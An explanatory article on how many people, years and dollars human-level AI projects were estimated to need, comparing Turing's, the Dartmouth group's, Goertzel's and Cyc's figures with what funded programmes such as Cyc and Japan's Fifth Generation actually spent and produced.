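# How many people and years a human-level AI project would need, and whether concentrating effort helps

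## What does it mean to ask how large a human-level AI project is?

Human-level artificial intelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a machine that can do the range of cognitive work a person can. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one task or a small family of tasks. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it could do little else until people reprogrammed it. In 1950, Alan Turing estimated the labour needed to build a general machine, and researchers have continued to estimate the people, years and money required. People also disagree about whether the work is too scattered to succeed.

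Two people can give very different estimates of the project's size without disagreeing, because one means a machine with the mind of a four-year-old and the other means one that could replace the whole professional workforce. They may also be counting different things, or only one of them may think that somebody already knows how to build the machine.

### Where the term came from

AI began in the 1950s with the general machine as its goal. Pei Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he last updated in February 2026, recalls that several ambitious projects failed and that mainstream researchers drifted during the 1970s and 1980s towards special-purpose systems. Around 2001 or 2002 Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who had moved into AI, was editing a book about general systems with Cassio Pennachin. Their working title was "Real AI", which he knew would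 annoy people. As Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he emailed friends for something better, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". (Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 article, though neither man knew it.)

In 2006 Goertzel and Bruce Klein, a futurist who handled the logistics, ran a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, for about forty researchers and paid for it themselves. An annual conference followed in 2008 and a journal in 2009. Goertzel told Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the workshop showed him how many AI researchers had ambitions to build AGI but kept quiet for fear of harming their reputations. He kept the conferences open to every approach. He also said that a main goal had been to make it easier to attract money and volunteers to his own projects.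 Some of the people who have estimated the size of an AGI project belonged to this circle and were seeking funding for their own designs, which is a reason to treat their low estimates with caution.

### Which machine?

Many in that community modeled progress toward AGI on child development. Bugaj and Goertzel (2009), in *AGI Preschool*, proposed virtual worlds, loosely like nursery schools, where people could teach and test early systems. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, reported on a workshop whose roadmap followed the same pattern, with milestones from birth to adulthood. They remarked that Deep Blue and IBM's later quiz champion, Watson, lacked the common sense of a typical five-year-old, let alone an educated professional.

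A toddler-level system appeals to planners because it seems to take little work. Peter Voss claims in *The Secret is Out* that his system reached the language and reasoning of a three- or four-year-old with less than ten person-years of effort. How much of the work toward an adult-level system this represents depends on what the later stages require. The roadmap for OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source project, had an "artificial toddler" as the second of six phases and devoted the later ones mainly to instruction, so a working toddler would leave comparatively little to program. But if reaching adult ability takes mechanisms that the toddler lacks, the effort spent on the toddler doesn't indicate how much an adult would take.

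Recent systems have not moved through those stages in order. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as its standard and scores systems on ten broad abilities drawn from the psychology of intelligence testing, each worth a tenth of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for storing new information in long-term memory, which small children can do. Newer models have made those totals out of date, but when a system's abilities are this uneven, how far along a project is will depend heavily on which abilities one counts.

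Another possible target is an AI that can do remote work, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, defines as work that a person can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. The definition excludes robotics, which has lagged, but includes the long, messy projects that employers give people. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours points out that such targets match poorly. The forecasting site Metaculus includes robotics in its definition of AGI, so meeting it could be harder than automating remote jobs. But that definition does not require carrying out long projects or producing new scientific insight, so a system could also meet it and still be useless in most remote jobs.

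Other targets compare the machine with professionals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) required AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because of the cost cap, a project would have to deliver a commercial product, not only a research result. The median expert on the institute's panel forecast 2050, assuming that such a system arrives before 2100. Hendrycks and colleagues set a smaller target, "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", meaning the abilities of one educated adult rather than everybody's combined know-how.

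Percentiles do not settle what "human-level" means either, because they depend on which people a system is compared with. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) repeats a well-known scale on which a "Competent" general system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a comparison with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. Matching the median of that sample probably takes less skill, but the paper's profile of a system with no marked weakness is above the median on all ten mental faculties it lists, while the older scale allows weaknesses on some tasks.

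Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, tries to avoid the word AGI. She proposes a far larger milestone, a population of AI systems that could keep copying itself indefinitely if all humans died. That would take chip factories, power plants and robots to repair them, so estimating its cost would mean estimating the cost of an industrial economy.

The wording of a question about human-level AI can greatly change the answer. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asks when a machine will be able to do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers, and when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so one would expect similar dates. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the latest survey, reports that respondents gave a 50% chance of reaching the target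 for tasks by 2042 and the target for occupations by 2098. The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so wide. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests one explanation, that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment, although AI Impacts' wording concerns only what machines could do. Wording presumably has a similar effect on estimates of how many people a project would need.

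### What the units count

Many estimates come in person-years. A person-year is one person working full time for one year, and a project's total is its team size multiplied by its duration. Ten people working for ten years and a hundred people working for one year both make 100 person-years, but the two projects are not equivalent in practice.

Suppose a project takes 100 person-years of labour and five large experiments, each lasting six months and depending on the results of the one before. The experiments take two and a half years whatever the size of the team. Ten people would need at least ten years to do the labour. A hundred people could do it in one year, but they would still have to wait for the experiments. If all hundred stay on the payroll for the full two and a half years, the project uses 250 person-years. The same project can therefore be described as 100 or 250 person-years,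 and a total given without a duration doesn't show which is meant. AI research does seem to involve this sort of waiting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes how long it takes researchers to learn whether a change to an algorithm has really improved a model. Large teams also lose time to coordination, so a hundred people rarely finish even the divisible work ten times as fast as ten people.

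Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, perform 10^25 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, a little under four months. Training compute is similar to person-years, but it multiplies time by the number of chips instead of the number of workers. Unlike person-years, it excludes the failed experiments before the final run unless the estimator adds them.

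A project can look large by headcount and small by compute, or the reverse. Voss says that his system had no cloud training cost, so staff time is nearly the whole expense. At a frontier laboratory, a company that trains the most capable general models of its day, a count of staff misses most of what the hardware contributes. Money puts both on one scale, but wages rise and the price of a given amount of computing falls, so comparing a budget from the 1980s with one from the 2020s means little without correcting for both. Most people want to know the calendar time, which is the hardest to derive from the other measures.

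### Engineering or discovery

Some estimators believe that a workable design already exists and only needs labour to build it. The design is often a cognitive architecture, a fixed arrangement of memories, processes and learning rules meant to support all of a mind's abilities. One of the best known, ACT-R, began as a theory of human thinking, and researchers use it to model tasks ranging from the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to controlling aircraft. An estimator can list an architecture's parts, guess the hours each will take and add them up. Goertzel and Yu draw a roadmap along these lines in *From here to AGI*. It starts with architectures that have large gaps in the code and too little testing, and ends with AGI systems that do practical jobs.

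Such a sum depends on the assumption that the finished parts will make a mind. Adams and colleagues, who wanted a roadmap, quote a warning from two architecture researchers, John Laird and Robert Wray, that an architecture that meets some of the requirements for general intelligence may not extend to the others while still meeting the first ones. If that is right, "80% complete" has no clear meaning. The roadmap workshop had neither a well-defined starting point nor an agreed target, and its participants ended up placing milestones on a map with no particular routes between them. Wang's sorting of projects by strategy suggests that problems are likely to appear late, either when a team tries to join abilities it built separately or when it reaches the limits of the one core technique it has been extending.

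Other people think the decisive ideas are still missing. If so, one can count the researchers and estimate the probability of success within a decade, but nobody can work out a finishing date from the number of staff. A thousand person-years might produce nothing, or someone might find the missing ideas next spring. More staff may well improve the odds, but nobody knows by how much.

One small poll suggests that AI researchers lean towards thinking AGI needs a fundamental discovery. The news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 of them in October 2026, and 52.4% held this view, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Another 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be. The respondents were given a common definition of AGI, but 22.3% said it already exists, so they can hardly all have had the same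 machine in mind.

Much present work does not fit neatly into either picture. A laboratory that trains a larger version of a design it already has can budget for the chips, staff and months it will need. It learns what the model can do only during or after training, so it can set a date for delivering the model but not for reaching human-level ability.

### Three meanings of concentration

People who want to concentrate AGI research can mean that many separate groups should build on one agreed design, that groups should pool their people and money in one team, or that one project should have exclusive authority, so that nobody else in a country or alliance may train the most capable systems.

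A field can have any of these without the others. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, come close to being one design. Wang's list of AGI projects includes only ChatGPT to represent them all, because they are similar enough at his level of description. But the companies that make them hire their own staff, buy their own computing and compete for the same customers, and no law reserves the work for one of them. The AGI community of 2012 was not concentrated in any sense. Adams and colleagues wrote that there were "nearly as many different AGI architectures as there are researchers". They asked for a common framework in which groups could collaborate and compare results, which is a milder step than a merger.

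If a government had hired all of those researchers into one institute, paid them from one budget and let them pursue a dozen architectures, the project would have been pooled but would have had no single design. It would not have been exclusive unless the government also barred outsiders from competing. A law that gave one company, perhaps with only fifty employees, the sole right to train the largest models would create exclusive authority without pooling anything. These three features need separate justifications. A shared design saves duplicated work, but everyone is stuck if the design is wrong. A pooled budget pays for experiments that no single group could afford. Exclusive authority does neither by itself. It removes rivals, which may make a project easier to control but could just as easily make it slower.

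## How many people and years did its would-be builders ask for?

Turing (1950) made the earliest headcount estimate, and he treated the whole job as engineering. He proposed an imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough to fool an average questioner about three times in ten after five minutes of questioning. He thought the machines of 1950 were probably fast enough already and that the remaining work was mostly writing the program, so he estimated how long that would take.

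### Turing's sum

Turing started from the brain's storage, which estimates at the time put at 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favoured the low end and supposed that most of that storage holds visual impressions, which a machine that only has to converse could largely do without. He wrote that he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10^9 digits, about half of what he gave as the content of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so at that rate the job would take 10^9 / 10^3 = 10^6 working days.

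Sixty people working for fifty years make 3,000 person-years, so they could do a million days of work only if each worked 333 days a year, with few weekends off. At a more usual 250 days a year, the job would take 4,000 person-years, or eighty people for fifty years. That correction is small next to the uncertainty in the storage figure. If the program needed 10^10 digits, the labour would be ten times as large. At 10^15, the top of the range, it would be about three billion person-years, more than a year's work for everybody then alive.

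Turing's estimate holds only "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", a condition that hides most of the difficulty because it rules out testing, rewriting and failed designs. He also assumed that the sixty people would know what to write, though he had only guessed the program's length and had no list of its parts.

He remarked that a faster method seemed desirable, and spent the rest of the paper on one. He argued that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience, and proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain has little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets". He didn't say how large the child program would be, but if it took 10^7 digits, which he considered practicable to store with 1950 equipment, sixty people could write it in about six months.

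Turing assumed that teaching the child machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child, and he did not expect the first machine to be a good one. An experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and then teach a changed version. This should be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that might fix it. But nobody can say in advance how many rounds it will take, and more programmers would not shorten a round. Turing had taught a small machine of this kind a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

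So the 3,000 person-years are the price of a method that Turing thought people should avoid, and he never put a price on the one he preferred. (Cyc, a later project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, came closest to the method he rejected.)

### Dartmouth and the fractional Einsteins

Five years later the founders of the field asked for far less. In the summer of 1955, John McCarthy and IBM's Nathaniel Rochester persuaded Claude Shannon and Marvin Minsky to join them in proposing a workshop, according to a memoir published by the National Academy of Sciences (2024). In the proposal they sent to the Rockefeller Foundation that August, they asked for ten men for two months, or about 1.7 person-years.

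McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, promised only that ten people could make "a significant advance" in a summer on one or more problems, such as getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves. They did not claim that the group could build a thinking machine in that time, and they said that nobody had yet formulated some of the ideas precisely. Like Turing, they were confident that the major obstacle was people's inability to write programs that took full advantage of existing computers, even though those computers might be too slow and small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions.

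A 2016 review of old AI forecasts by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's account that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. The New York Times' *John McCarthy, Pioneer in Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 84* (2011) also reports a ten-year goal and says the Pentagon helped pay for the project. No such machine was built in that decade.

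Afterwards he made a remark that people still repeat with varying numbers. In the New York Times version, the job would take "1.8 Einsteins" and a tenth of what the Manhattan Project used. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the remark to 1978 and gives the figures as 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project. He may well have told the joke more than once. The Manhattan Project cost roughly $2 billion in 1940s money, so the two versions come to about $200 million and $600 million, a threefold difference not worth trying to resolve. It matters more that both versions include Einsteins, because a funder can decide to spend a given sum but can't simply hire scientists of that ability.

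When people asked John McCarthy for a date for human-level AI, he answered "five to 500 years", according to the Los Angeles Times' *John McCarthy dies at 84; the father of artificial intelligence* (2011). The range was so wide because researchers had not yet fully identified the main problems, and he thought the work needed at least one stroke of genius and possibly several. Once the right idea arrived, a few years might be enough. His estimate reflects the discovery view of AGI and gives no person-year total.

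### Goertzel's staff list

Ben Goertzel believed that he already had the design. In October 2010 he finished a draft of a long book about CogPrime, the cognitive architecture that his open-source OpenCog project was building. AGI enthusiasts often asked him what fast progress would take, and whether it meant a Manhattan Project. He replied with what he called the minimal team for reasonably fast progress:

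| Role | People |
|---|---|
| AI programmers | 10 |
| Programmers to make OpenCog run efficiently across many machines | 5 |
| Robotics | 5 |
| Virtual world for the system to live in | 5 |
| System administrator | 1 |
| Software testers | 2 |
| Project manager | 1 |
| Documentation | 1 |
| Goertzel and his long-time partner Cassio Pennachin, coordinating | 2 |
| Business manager | 1 |
| **Total** | **33** |

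He allowed $130,000 a year for each person, including overheads, assuming an American city cheaper than Silicon Valley. That comes to $4.29 million a year for 33 people. Hardware and an office raised the total to $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. The labour over those five years is 165 person-years. He admitted that the job might take as few as three years or as many as eight, which gives a range of 99 to 264 person-years. Moving to Brazil or China would have lowered the cost to between $10 million and $13 million, and moving to Silicon Valley would have raised it to $35 million, mainly because of wages; the amount of work would barely change.

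The $25 million was to pay only for the first stage, an "AGI toddler", so it isn't Goertzel's price for human-level AI. He told a reader that getting from there to a prize-winning machine scientist might not take a great deal longer, but he didn't estimate how many people or how much money that would need.

The budget also leaves out earlier work on the design. Goertzel had been refining it since about 1996, and from 1998 to 2001 his company Webmind had a 45-person AGI research team, which could have put in up to 135 person-years if it was at full strength throughout. Later work had produced code for perhaps 40% of the design. A group starting from nothing would have needed more than 165 person-years, even if everything in the plan was right.

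Goertzel acknowledged that the design still contained several research problems, each the size of a doctoral thesis, and he trusted his own sense of which such problems are tractable. If there were ten, each with an independent 90% chance of being solved on schedule, the chance of solving all ten on schedule would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. He gave no such numbers, and if one approach to a problem fails, another may work. But his plan needed nearly all of the parts to work, and the staff list assigns no one to redesign the system if some of them didn't.

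### The same toddler at three prices

*OpenCog AGI Toddler Project*, a 2011 draft by Goertzel and Gino Yu, his partner at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, promised the rough general intelligence of a three- or four-year-old by 2015 for $3 million. About fifteen people would work for four years, or 60 person-years, to finish the remaining 60% of the design on a budget of $750,000 a year, including hardware and rent. Hong Kong's low wages help to explain why the money fell to about an eighth of Goertzel's 2010 figure, but not why the labour fell by nearly two-thirds for the same kind of system. The team was also less than half the size he had called minimal.

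In December 2013, Goertzel (2013) asked for still more money, $80 million, along with 80 scientists and engineers for eight years, in *Jeffrey Epstein IV Foundation AGI Initiative R&D Funding Proposal*. This time the plan extended to an adult mind. Inside a game world, the system would pass tests for three-year-olds in year three, five-year-olds in year five, eight-year-olds in year six and adults in year seven. By year eight it was to score well on an ordinary adult IQ test, analyse genomic data like a graduate student and modify its own algorithms.

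The odd jump from five-year-old to adult in two years follows from the plan's main assumption, that the staff would mostly write software for the first five years and mostly teach for the last three. Goertzel therefore called the step to adulthood "a smaller leap". The plan repeats Turing's child machine idea, but adds an estimate of what the program would take and limits the teaching to three years, which leaves little time to build anything the child version turns out to lack.

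The headcount came from a staffing rule of 25 people for one central team and five for "each of the other 11 teams", which makes 80. But the proposal lists only eleven teams in all, so the rule gives 75. The cost figures don't agree either. The yearly totals in the cost table add up to $85 million, the bottom line is $69 million before administrative costs, and the request is for $80 million. The scan may have garbled some of the figures, and Goertzel called the estimate crude and preliminary. Still, five is a convenient size for a team, and he didn't estimate the hours that any module would take.

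The copies of the 2011 draft and the 2013 proposal now circulating come from the US Justice Department's released files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender. Independent websites index the files and show text that software extracted from scans, which contains errors. The draft is marked as not yet for distribution. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, his account of the released emails, Goertzel confirms that he sought research money from Epstein over about seventeen years and received some, but he does not mention the $80 million request. He says he regrets the dealings.

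### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Target | Team and duration | Person-years | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Convincing play in the imitation game | 60 people, 50 years | 3,000 | None given |
| McCarthy and colleagues, 1955 | An advance on some problems of AI | 10 people, 2 months | 1.7 | — |
| Goertzel's staff list, 2010 | AGI toddler | 33 people, 5 years | 165 | $25 million |
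| Goertzel and Yu, 2011 | Mind of a 3–4-year-old | 15 people, 4 years | 60 | $3 million |
| Goertzel, 2013, first phase | Mind of a 3–5-year-old, plus specialist skills | 80 people, 5 years | 400 | About $45 million |
| Goertzel, 2013, whole plan | Adult mind | 80 people, 8 years | 640 | $80 million |

The Dartmouth figure isn't comparable with the others, because its target was a summer's progress. Of the rest, only Turing's and the full 2013 plan aimed at an adult's abilities, and they differ by a factor of about five. Their closeness means little because they were calculated in unrelated ways. Turing divided the length of a text by a typing rate, while the 2013 figure is a team size multiplied by a schedule. If Turing had chosen 10^10 digits, which was within the range he quoted, the gap would have been nearly fiftyfold.

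The toddler rows make a better comparison, since one person produced all three figures, for one design, within little more than three years. The estimates went from 165 person-years down to 60 and then up to 400. Some of the rise in 2013 is extra work, because that plan added genomics, theorem proving and automated programming to the toddler's skills, but a stable method of estimating would not have varied this much. Peter Voss claimed to have reached a similar stage with under ten person-years, which widens the range to more than fortyfold.

 

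All of these planners also assumed that labour was the scarce input. Turing doubted that computers needed to be faster. The Dartmouth group saw the lack of programs as the obstacle. Goertzel and Yu put computing hardware at under a tenth of their budget, and the yearly hardware figures in the 2013 proposal add up to $2.85 million out of $80 million. If computing power was the scarce input, more staff would not have made up for the shortage.

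### The dates passed

OpenCog's published roadmap set "Full-On Human Level AGI" for 2019–2021. The 2011 draft gave around 2023 as a conjectured date by which a system with ordinary human common sense and some superhuman skills might be achieved. The 2013 plan would have finished around the end of 2021 if it had started on time. OpenCog produced neither toddler-level AI by 2015 nor adult-level AI by any of these dates. Goertzel has since moved on to a successor, Hyperon.

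Goertzel's defence is that nobody funded the plan. He has said that, as far as he can recall, every projection he made about his own work assumed adequate funding, and the sums that arrived were tiny. He puts Epstein's total at about $360,000. In 2014, when the $80 million project might have been getting under way, Epstein gave $70,000, of which $45,000 helped meet the matching requirement of a Hong Kong government grant. OpenCog also had other donors, the grant itself and some commercial work, but all this was far too little to pay 80 salaries.

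The defence is consistent with his own arithmetic. The Hong Kong project had six programmers in 2011. At that rate, 165 person-years of work would take more than 27 years, so the 2010 budget implies that there would be no toddler-level AI by 2015. The missed dates count against the roadmap as a forecast, since a forecast ought to allow for the chance that the money won't come. But they are little evidence of whether 33 well-paid people could have done it in five years.

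Goertzel did say how wrong he would have to be before he changed course. In an online discussion he guessed that his design could reach human-level AGI in three to ten years with adequate funding, which he put at $10 million a year for a decade, or perhaps as little as $1.5 million a year if all went well. If it took five times as long, he would consider the work roughly as worthwhile. If it took ten times as long, he would think seriously about brain scanning, quantum hardware or a quite different AGI design. Few people who make such forecasts name a threshold. But his was thirty to a hundred years, counted only from when the funding arrived, so it could not have been reached within an ordinary career.

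Partial results might have tested the design earlier, but Goertzel argued that 40% of a brain does not give 40% of a brain's abilities, and that his team had chosen which 40% to build mainly to suit paying customers. This may be true, though it also means that a disappointing half-built system would not count against the design.

Webmind is the nearest thing to a funded trial of Goertzel's plan. He has described it as well funded for a brief period, and its research team of 45 was larger than the 33 he asked for in 2010. Under his leadership, the team worked for about three years on an early form of the same design without producing a toddler-level AI. It is not a clean test of the later plan, because its computers were much weaker than those of 2010 and Goertzel says it taught his group what to avoid.

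A funder who accepted the 2013 proposal could have learned more, because it set milestones for every year. By the end of year three, after roughly 240 person-years, the system had to pass an intelligence test for three-year-olds. Passing might not have shown that the project was close to AGI, though. Goertzel recalls that nobody funded a scheme he devised to adapt standard children's IQ tests for machines. He now says that modern language models would pass those tests but are not yet AGI.

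## What happened to the large, long programmes that were funded?

Goertzel could say that his plan was never funded, but three larger programmes were, each for ten years or longer. Cyc, which began in 1984, was an attempt to write down common sense by hand. Japan's Fifth Generation project (1982–1992) built computers for logical reasoning, and the European Union's Human Brain Project (2013–2023) aimed to simulate a human brain. Cyc is the most useful for judging estimates because its founders published an early estimate in person-years and later published what they had spent.

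### Common sense by the paragraph

In the 1970s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote a program that searched for mathematical concepts by following rules of thumb. It rediscovered prime numbers but then stopped finding anything interesting. Its successor could also invent new rules of thumb, but it got stuck too. Lenat concluded that people avoid this because they can draw on a huge stock of general knowledge. The expert systems of the time, which applied a specialist's rules, had a related weakness, in that a medical system given a description of a rusty car with reddish spots might diagnose measles.

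Writing down that general knowledge was too big a job for a professor and a few students. According to Stanford Magazine, a group of American companies, including Motorola, Kodak and Hewlett-Packard, set up a joint research company in 1982 because they feared that Japan would take over the computer market. The company, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), had plenty of money for long projects, and Lenat moved to its base in Austin, Texas, in 1984. Japan's Fifth Generation project was a large part of what the companies feared, so one concentrated programme helped bring about the funding for another.

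*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) defined common sense as what an encyclopedia's writers assume readers already know, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. The staff would take an article from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, translate it into a formal notation, and add whatever a reader needs to know to make sense of it. They started with a short entry on coke, the fuel, and had to add that half a piece of coke is still a piece of coke, and that people run industrial processes because the products are worth more than the ingredients.

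John McCarthy gave the team a harder example, two sentences stating that Napoleon died on St Helena and that Wellington was saddened. A reader infers that Wellington was still alive and that somebody told him. To let a program infer the same, the team wrote rules about how news of famous people travels, then rules about why people pass it on, and finally built a tree of human goals with self-preservation near the top.

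Lenat and his colleagues thought that the encyclopedia held about 400 types of article. (Lions and tigers shared a type, but cheese and cheesemaking did not.) They planned to slowly encode one article of each type themselves, about 1% of the total. From 1988 to 1993, between 10 and 50 lightly trained people would then add the other 30,000 or so by copying the nearest existing entry and changing what differed. Somebody entering Britannia metal, for instance, would start from the entry for pewter.

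They estimated that this second phase would take about 150 person-years, or thirty people for five years, at what they considered a conservative rate of one paragraph per person per day. Most of the articles were a paragraph long, and 30,000 paragraphs would take 120 person-years at 250 working days a year, so the estimate leaves a little room for longer articles. But the 400 sample articles averaged two and a half paragraphs, and if the rest had been as long, the total would have been 300 person-years. The estimate also leaves out the researchers' own work, which included the first half of the common-sense knowledge and went much more slowly.

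Accounts of Cyc often quote a different estimate, 250,000 rules and 350 person-years, which comes from a popular Time-Life book of 1986. The two estimates may not conflict if this one includes the researchers' labour. The choice of encyclopedia changes the estimate far more than the difference between them. Lenat and colleagues noted that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* has nine times as many articles as the desk encyclopedia, each about five times as long, so at their rate it would have taken 6,750 person-years.

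They thought they could schedule the work because, in their view, AI had for years understood enough about representing knowledge and "no one has sat down and done it". They also expected that later articles would need almost no new common sense. In autumn 1985 each article required dozens of new common-sense entries, and they guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would settle at about 0.1 per article. At that rate, 30,000 articles would need 3,000 new entries, compared with 720,000 at two dozen per article. The schedule depended heavily on this drop, which nobody had yet seen.

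To their credit, they also wrote down what would count as failure. If they could not represent one example of each type of article within a few years, they would need to rethink the whole project. If they were nowhere near finishing the encyclopedia after ten years, they would replan, perhaps by having the system read some of the remaining articles itself.

### What the person-years bought

Ten years later, Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the project had taken 100 person-years. It had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms, which are statements the system takes as given, such as "You have to be awake to eat." The project therefore spent about twelve minutes per axiom, including the time spent building the software.

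By that measure Cyc was not over budget, since it had used two-thirds of the labour estimated for the second phase alone. But the team had changed the job around 1990, when they stopped working through the encyclopedia's contents and concentrated on what its writers leave unsaid. They had also changed much of how Cyc represented knowledge. Their first notation, a set of records with labelled slots, handled sentences like "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" awkwardly, so they moved to a form of logic. They dropped numerical certainty scores because dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. They also had to split one common pool of statements into separate contexts, since "you can usually see people's noses" is false in the dark. So AI researchers had not understood enough about representation in 1985, though the team did find fixes that worked.

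Lenat argued that a program needs a good deal of knowledge before it can learn to read. To identify which kind of pen is meant in "The box is in the pen", for example, it needs information about the rough sizes of boxes and pens. He said that statistics about which words occur together would not settle such cases. A million hand-entered axioms were supposed to be enough for the system to start gathering more knowledge by reading and by machine learning from the mid-1990s. In 1995 he wrote that Cyc was moving toward that point. He also wrote that he and Mary Shepherd had started out knowing that they had "little chance of success", which is gloomier than the article they published in 1985.

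The system never began to teach itself, and Lenat's estimate of how much knowledge it needed kept changing. In 1991 he expected to reach the break-even point in 1994 or 1995, at about ten million facts. In 2001, with about 1.5 million entries, he hoped that internet volunteers would help raise the total by 2007 to 100 million, roughly the number he thought a typical person knows.

| | Person-years | Money | Content |
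|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 estimate | 150, second phase only | — | About 30,000 encyclopedia articles |
| 1995 | 100 | — | 1 million axioms |
| 2002 | 600 | $60 million | About 1.5 million assertions (2001) |
| Early 2020s | 2,000 | $200 million | About 30 million assertions |

Stanford Magazine published the 2002 figures for labour and money. The last row uses the count from *Cyc*, Yuxi Liu's 2025 online essay, written as an obituary for the project. Both sets of figures work out at $100,000 per person-year.

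The middle rows suggest that extra people added much less. The first 100 person-years produced a million axioms, and the next 500 or so only half a million more. These figures exaggerate the slowdown, because the team left MCC around the end of 1994 to become a company, Cycorp, and some of its staff then worked on customers' contracts. Entries came much faster in the later years, probably in part because many were specialist facts for those customers, which are easier to write down than the rules of everyday life.

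The final 2,000 person-years are about thirteen times the estimate of 150, or nearly six times the estimate of 350. Cyc's builders wrote far more than they had planned to, but the system still didn't learn by reading or run scientific experiments, both of which Lenat had hoped for. The figure is therefore at best a lower bound on the effort his route would have required.

### How people read the result

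Cyc did find customers. The search engine Lycos used it for a while to work out which sense of a word people meant. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system was meant to return candidates with its reasoning for each, which is useful in medicine. But the staff had to add new medical knowledge and build a new interface for the job, and Cyc's general stock of common sense was supposed to make that sort of work easy.

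Liu found no evidence that Cyc had any general intelligence and said Cycorp's secrecy had made matters worse. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc a "catastrophic failure" in a 2015 book, because it needed endless data entry and could not develop on its own. Outsiders had few ways to check Cyc's abilities, because Cycorp kept most of the system private and didn't compete on the public tests that other AI groups used.

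Sympathetic commentators separate Cyc's goal from its method. The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram, who knew Lenat's work well, agrees wholeheartedly in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) that a useful AI must have a lot of knowledge of the world built in, and treats how to encode it as a separate question. Shortly before Lenat died, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that language models lack the explicit, checkable reasoning that Cyc could offer, and that language models and Cyc should work together.

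That may be right, but it doesn't show that the 1984 plan was sound. Lenat wanted the axioms written by hand because he thought programs could not otherwise learn to read. Language models have since learned from text to handle sentences like the one about the pen, without starting from a million hand-written axioms. Nobody in 1984 had the computing power or the digitised text to train one, so he may have been right that machine learning would fail at the time and still wrong that writing axioms would succeed.

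### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry wanted the country's computer makers to lead the world instead of following IBM. Its planners talked of machines that could hold conversations, interpret pictures and translate between languages with a vocabulary of 100,000 words. In 1982 the ministry opened an institute in Tokyo, known as ICOT, under Kazuhiro Fuchi. It started with about 40 researchers on loan, mostly from the big electronics firms, and grew to about 100. That is between 400 and 1,000 person-years over the decade, not counting the engineers who built the hardware at their own companies. The government spent a little over ¥50 billion, roughly $300 million to $400 million. Early plans assumed the companies would put in a similar sum, but they didn't.

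Fuchi's group decided at the start to build parallel computers for logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. ICOT bet that many processors drawing inferences at once would be fast enough to make the intelligent applications possible. It aimed for between 100 million and a billion inferences a second, thousands of times the speed of ordinary machines at the time.

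The institute built such machines, one with 512 processors, along with an operating system and a programming language for them. It also wrote demonstration programs for tasks such as legal reasoning, but it did not produce the planned computer that could converse and translate. When the project closed in 1992, the ministry offered the software free to anybody, and a two-year follow-up moved it onto ordinary computers, but few people took it up.

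Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems, helped alarm Americans about the project with a 1983 book. Ten years later he led an American panel that studied Japanese work on knowledge-based systems. The panel credited ICOT for its parallel computing but found it had done little for the practical systems Japanese companies were using.

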